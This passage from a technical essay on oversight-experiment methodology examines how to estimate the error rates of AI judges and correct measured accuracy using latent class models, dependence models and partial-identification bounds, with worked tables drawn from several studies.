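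Human labels have the same limitation. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* points out that error rates calculated against a fallible annotator measure agreement with that annotator. Hui and Walter note that treating an imperfect standard as perfect exaggerates the errors of the test under study. A latent class model can help by treating the human grader as another imperfect rater.

Grouping answers without a reference creates a different problem, because the judge's decisions about which answers match can be inconsistent. Suppose ten overseers answer the question about the nerve palsy. Four write "midbrain", two write "the brainstem" and four write "reticular formation". A lenient judge accepts "the brainstem" as equivalent to each of the other answers, but correctly treats "midbrain" and "reticular formation" as different. The groups then depend on how the experimenter handles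 this inconsistency.

| Grouping rule | Group sizes | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Join all answers linked by a chain of matches** | 10 | All ten appear to agree |
| **Require every pair to match, "brainstem" joins "midbrain"** | 6 and 4 | Midbrain |
| **Require every pair to match, "brainstem" joins "reticular formation"** | 4 and 6 | Reticular formation |
| **Keep "brainstem" separate** | 4, 2 and 4 | Tie |

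If the third row were typical of the experiment, the model would assign low reliability to the overseers who wrote "midbrain", although their answer was right.

Sensible matching rules can cause this even when the judge makes no mistakes. With a 1% tolerance, 100 matches 100.9 and 100.9 matches 101.8, but 100 does not match 101.8. A judge that rarely makes mistakes can also often merge two groups of answers that differ in meaning. With five answers in each group, the judge makes 25 comparisons between them, and under the chain rule a single false match merges the groups. If the false-match rate is 2% and errors are independent, the groups would merge 40% of the time.

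Without human labels, experimenters can count the sets of three answers in which the judge says two pairs match but the third doesn't. The nerve palsy answers contain 32 such sets out of 120. Each one means that the judge made a mistake or the matching rule is not a true equivalence. A low count is weaker evidence about the judge's accuracy, because a judge can be consistently wrong. To avoid grouping answers through chains of matches, the experimenter can write one reference version of each candidate answer, compare every overseer's answer with those versions, and have a person review any answer that matches more than one.

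Even when the answers are grouped perfectly, agreement among overseers can mislead. In a debate, most overseers who are wrong will give the dishonest debater's answer. If that debater persuades six overseers out of ten, the wrong answer has majority support. The overseers' errors have a common cause, so the assumption that they are independent fails.

### Asking the same judge ten times

The cheapest way to get several ratings is to query one judge repeatedly. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) at Google tested whether a latent class model can use such ratings. They took 150 items from the main VerifyBench set and 100 from the hard set. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged every item ten times under each of three prompts. One prompt included the reference, another included it and also asked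 how difficult the item was to judge, and the third left it out. This produced 52,500 judgments in 42 settings, each a combination of model, prompt and item set. Zhang and Martinez withheld the human labels, which record whether an answer agrees with the reference, from the latent class model and used them to check its estimates.

The ten ratings were far from independent. On the main set, the correlation between two ratings of the same item, after accounting for its true state, was between 0.50 and 0.93. By the formula for effective votes, ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. More ratings would add little, even for Qwen3-1.7B, whose ratings were the least correlated of the seven judges under the standard prompt. Going from ten to twenty would raise its effective number of ratings from 1.81 to 1.89, and no number of ratings would raise it above 1.99. The judge's estimates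 of item difficulty explained at most 35% of the excess variation.

The standard latent class model treats the number of times a judge accepts each item as a mixture of two binomial distributions, one for matching answers and one for the rest. A judge that makes the same mistake on an item ten times produces a count of 0 or 10, which the model treats as evidence of accuracy. In all 42 settings, the model's 95% interval for the false acceptance rate, 1 − Sp, excluded the value from the human labels, and the model overestimated J, by a median of 0.31.

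Zhang and Martinez replaced the binomial distributions with *beta-binomial* ones. Each answer has its own probability of being accepted, which varies around the judge's average for matching or non-matching answers. One extra parameter, the correlation ρ, describes how consistent an answer's ratings are.

Three ratings per answer are enough for the standard model, but estimating ρ as well takes more. With ρ there are four unknowns, and four ratings supply four independent proportions, but two different solutions can fit them. For example, a solution in which half the answers match and J is 0.75 predicts exactly the same proportions as one in which a quarter match and J is 0.56. Five ratings give a unique solution for almost all parameter values. If ρ is 1, every repeated rating is identical, so no number of ratings is enough.

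On the main set, 90% of the new model's intervals contained the human-label value, both for the false acceptance rate and for the share of matching answers. But its intervals for the false acceptance rate were 53 percentage points wide on average, compared with 4 for the standard model. An experimenter can't correct a score knowing only that the judge accepts between 5% and 58% of wrong answers.

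The results depended heavily on J. The table gives the new model's average errors across all 42 settings.

| True J | Settings | Error in share of matching answers | Error in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Below 0.2** | 14 | 33.5 points | 0.620 |
| **0.2 to 0.5** | 5 | 12.0 points | 0.161 |
| **0.5 to 0.8** | 13 | 4.6 points | 0.105 |
| **Above 0.8** | 10 | 2.7 points | 0.101 |

When J is small, the counts hardly distinguish matching answers from the rest. J was zero or negative in seven settings, all on the hard set without a reference. The model assumes a positive J, so it could not represent the judges in these settings, and its intervals missed both error rates in all seven.

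The new model can also overestimate J for good judges if they are very consistent. In simulations with a J of 0.75 and ten ratings, the overestimate was 0.10 when ρ was 0.75 and 0.19 when ρ was 0.90. Six of the seven judges had a ρ above 0.7 on the main set with the standard prompt, so the repair probably removes only part of the bias for judges like these.

### What a few labels add

Zhang and Martinez then gave the model human labels for 10% of the items. Where J was positive, the average error in the share of matching answers fell from 12.2 points to 2.7. Where it was zero or negative, the error fell from 27.3 points to 4.0.

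These gains are overstated because the researchers chose labelled items that matched at about the same rate as the full set, which gave the model nearly the value it was meant to estimate. An experimenter who doesn't yet know which answers match cannot choose items this way. A separate simulation labelled a random sample of 50 out of 500 items, with ρ = 0.5. The table gives the typical error in points (root mean squared error).

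| Method | J = 0.75 | J = 0.20 | J = −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Beta-binomial model with 50 labels** | 3.7 | 6.4 | 5.9 |
| **PPI with 50 labels** | 4.8 | 8.9 | 10.8 |
| **50 labels alone** | 6.8 | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| **Beta-binomial model without labels** | 8.3 | 31.8 | 37.5 |
| **Majority vote of ten ratings** | 6.7 | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Fifty labels alone gave more accurate estimates than the unlabelled model in every column, even though the simulated data followed that model exactly. At J = 0.75 the unlabelled model was also less accurate than a majority vote. Adding labels to the model gave the best result in each column. However, real judges will not fit the model as closely as the simulated data did, and PPI does not assume that they do.

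Labeling some answers did not improve the model's predictions of which other answers matched. Where J was positive, the labels made the model slightly worse at ranking matching answers above non-matching ones, because with few labels it sometimes got the direction of the judge's errors wrong.

### Modelling the dependence between judges

Using several different judges avoids the correlation between repeated ratings from one judge, but different judges' errors can also be correlated. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) models this with a term for each pair of judges that makes their agreement more or less likely. In the most flexible version, these terms depend on the true label. The model can then give less weight to agreement between two judges that usually agree regardless of the true label.

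They tested it with six language models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks with two possible labels each. They fitted the model without true labels.

| Task | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Pairwise dependence model |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance of a passage to a question** | 82% | 90% |
| **Toxicity of a comment** | 72% | 79% |
| **Factual consistency of a summary** | 61% | 68% |

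These are clear gains in label accuracy, but the experiment did not test whether the model correctly estimates each judge's Se and Sp, and a correction needs accurate estimates of both. The experiment also used 1,000 to 3,000 items per task, more than many oversight experiments have.

Three judges are too few for such a model. Their verdicts can form eight patterns, which give seven independent proportions, and the independence model already has seven unknowns. Six judges give 63 independent proportions, more than the 43 unknowns in the most flexible pairwise model.

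The form of the dependence matters too. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025), in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, compared models for medical tests in simulations. The independence model did badly under most kinds of dependence. A popular alternative, in which one hidden trait of each patient accounts for all dependence, sometimes did even worse when the correlations varied widely between pairs of tests. A model with a separate correlation for each pair did best overall. Panels of language models could easily have such uneven correlations, for example if two judges come from the same family and a third is a script.

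Ameur and colleagues compared a random human audit of 10% of items with a three-judge estimate that uses no human labels and assumes the judges are independent. As the simulated dependence between judges grew, the three-judge estimate's average error rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while the audit's error never exceeded 1.0. They also show that the size of the dependence cannot be determined from the three judges' verdicts, so a limit on it has to come from another source, such as human labels.

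### When only bounds remain

Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, ask what can be inferred from the verdicts if the judges' errors may depend on one another in any way. Without further assumptions, nothing can be inferred about accuracy. If the judges voted in the same way on matching and non-matching answers, any pattern of verdicts could arise with any share of matching answers from 0 to 100%. Assuming that matching answers get at least as many acceptances as others does not help, because the numbers could be equal.

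Minimum values for Se and Sp do narrow the range. If Se is at least *a* and Sp is at least *b*, and the judge accepts a share *p* of answers, then

(*p* + *b* − 1)/*b* ≤ θ ≤ *p*/*a*

The upper limit holds because the judge accepts at least a fraction *a* of the matching answers, so θ cannot exceed *p*/*a*. The lower limit holds because the judge wrongly accepts at most a fraction 1 − *b* of the non-matching answers.

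Chen, Rambachan and Tamer applied such bounds to toxicity labels from GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2 on 1,000 responses. Experts had labeled 65% of the responses toxic. Using minimum values based on the expert labels, and allowing for sampling error in those values, they put the toxic share between 46.8% and 74.4%. When they kept only the number of models that flagged each response, the bounds widened to 30.8% and 78.8%. Experimenters should therefore save each judge's individual verdicts.

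These bounds suit oversight experiments better than a single corrected score because they allow Se and Sp to differ between protocols, as long as both stay above the minimum values. Suppose Se is at least 0.90 and Sp at least 0.95 under both protocols, and measured accuracy is 39% for the baseline and 56% for debate. True accuracy is then between 36% and 43% for the baseline and between 54% and 62% for debate, so debate improves accuracy by 10 to 26 points, before accounting for sampling error. If the baseline's measured accuracy were 50%, its range would be 47% to 56%, which overlaps with debate's, and we could not tell which protocol is better.

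### When an unlabelled estimate is usable

An estimate made without human labels can serve as a rough check on the share of answers that match the references when J is well above 0.5 and at least three judges err for different reasons. A script, a trained classifier and a language model are a better combination than three language models. The experiment also needs hundreds of answers under each protocol, a separate fit for each protocol, and references that experts have already checked.

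The judges' verdicts alone cannot establish that J is high enough. In Zhang and Martinez's study, the model's estimate of J was least accurate for the judges with the lowest true J. They recommend estimating J from a small labelled sample before relying on a model fitted without labels. If those labels are a random sample of the experiment's answers, PPI or a weighted average can use them directly. A latent class model is then mainly worth adding when the experimenter also wants a probability for each answer.

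Those probabilities can help decide which answers people should check, provided every answer keeps a known chance of selection. The benefit may be small. In a simulation by Ameur and colleagues, a uniform random audit had only about 8% more variance than an audit with the best possible allocation.

An unlabelled estimate is not good enough to support a claim that one protocol beats another by a few points. It is also unsafe when the judges have no reference, when all the ratings come from one model, or when an AI overseer may share the judges' mistakes. An experimenter who cannot get human labels for the experiment can report each judge's raw score separately, with bounds based on minimum values of Se and Sp from an earlier labelled study of similar answers.
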